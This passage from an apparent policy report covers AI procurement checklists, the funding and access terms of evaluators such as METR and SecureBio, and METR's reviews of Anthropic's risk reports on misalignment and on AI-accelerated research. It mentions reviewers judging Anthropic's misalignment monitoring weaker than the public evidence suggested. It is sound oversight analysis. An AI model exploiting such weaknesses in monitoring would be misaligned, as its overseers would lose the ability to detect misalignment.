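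Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often relied on outside certifications, such as SOC 2 reports on a company's data controls or ISO standards, as a shortcut for judging whether a supplier was competently run. The agencies had no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour or bias. This suggests that buyers who cannot judge technical answers would use an outside assessment if one were available. The researchers advise the Coalition not to base its own quality certification on the factsheets alone, and suggest combining documents with independent audits, pilots or tests.

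Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, too few to represent the whole market. They recruited partly through personal contacts, concentrated on people active in the Coalition, and volunteered with it themselves. Every supplier they interviewed had 200 employees or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about frontier developers. But companies that join a disclosure scheme are probably more open than those that don't, which makes their thin answers more worrying.

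### Checklists and the shortage of experts

An earlier study found similar problems on the buyers' side. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) discussed two checklists with officials who had seen them used in the Canadian, Brazilian and Singaporean governments. The checklists were Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and a World Economic Forum guide that governments can adapt.

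They concluded that the checklists are useful as reminders for experts, but that governments do not have enough experts to complete them. Some agencies had a good deal of expertise, while others might have none. For example, a purchasing officer might accept that a tool for predicting reoffending is fair because it is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. An expert would check whether the tool's mistakes rated Black defendants too dangerous and white defendants not dangerous enough. Researchers at a Harvard laboratory also looked for ways to satisfy the wording of the World Economic Forum guide while defeating its purpose. For instance, a supplier could claim that its algorithm was too complex to explain, when a simple one would often do equally well.

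Some governments had expert units that could help, but officials said it was hard to get agencies to ask for that help. The units had time to encourage agencies only because governments were buying just a few AI systems a year.

Other AI projects never went through a checklist. One city filmed parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood and analysed the footage with AI, but the project cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. Another government bought software for managing welfare cases without realising that AI would decide the order in which staff saw the cases. In Brazil, public bodies built most of their AI themselves, so purchasing rules did not apply to it. Some agencies did not know that the checklists existed.

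These are officials' recollections from a small group of governments that started early, and they predate the current US rules. Still, they point to a weakness that someone reading only the text of a rule would miss. A strict audit requirement has no effect on a purchase that nobody recognises as AI, and counting completed audits would not uncover the missed purchase.

### The terms on which evaluators work

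METR, which has assessed several frontier developers, does not accept payment from them. It does use their models and significant free computing credit, which it discloses along with its funders. Its funders include foundations, private donors and the UK AI Security Institute. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is roughly seven times the yearly budget of the US government's testing body.

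METR therefore depends on companies for access more than for money. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Most of the reports therefore cover models from two companies that chose to give METR access, as one would expect if willing companies differ from the rest.

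METR has gained more freedom to publish its findings. In 2023, its staff tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to reveal what they found. In a 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control, according to METR. METR still restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names (METR 2026). This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues able to question the analysis.

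SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, sometimes asks developers to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses whether they did and never lets payment depend on the results. SecureBio writes its own public reports and shows them to the developer first. The developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot use redaction to hide a poor result. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details on its own initiative and says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

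SecureBio keeps some test questions private and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass those questions. This protects the test's accuracy but makes it harder for developers to fix the problems it finds. The engineers who fixed ChatGPT Agent within a day had a full description of the attack, which a summary score would not have given them.

Both organisations describe their own rules and benefit from looking independent. An evaluator that accepted worse terms would have little reason to publish them.

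### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its wording. METR then wrote three pieces on matters covered in the August report.

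| Subject and date | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; removed nothing | Risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Speed of AI research, 5 November | Staff, internal data and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the best evidence | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before |
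| Risks from automated research, 5 November | The same | Could redact non-public information | Risk was low in July, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the first of these relatively lightweight. After hearing from Anthropic, they changed some wording and improved a method, but did not change any conclusions. They agreed that the risk was low but thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review therefore could not see all the evidence behind it, although Anthropic removed nothing from the review itself.

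The second assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks and equipment in its offices and could use its internal tools. The misalignment reviewers had started before that arrangement and did not get the same access.

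METR's estimate is based partly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's final estimate was about two, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration.

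Readers cannot narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk that METR was assessing, but readers cannot tell how far Anthropic was also protecting its lead.

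METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. This is much better than silent editing, but the public still has to trust METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had objected to this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's reading of the redacted evidence without publishing any of it.

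### What access revealed, and who controlled it

Even with redactions, the reviews gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had left out. The public version of the August report stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was able to question whether the models had stayed below the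 warning threshold partly because it had seen the private version.

Anthropic also kept control of the scope. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. An evaluator working by invitation can report such a change but not prevent it. METR criticised redactions even though it acknowledged that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies. Economic theory predicts this pressure on an unpaid assessor. METR's criticism is encouraging, but one case cannot show how often evaluators hold back.

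METR also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bak-Coleman said the AI Evaluator Forum's standard overlooks this kind of conflict. It will probably happen again because so few people are qualified to do this work.

The reviewers who saw a single document published everything they wrote, while the team with staff interviews and internal data had to leave out most of its best evidence. The reviews covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but deeper access gives a company more to remove. Redactions also affect the records of what companies do, because a count such as the Belfer Center's cannot include a fault that a company redacts from a report, whether or not the company fixes it.
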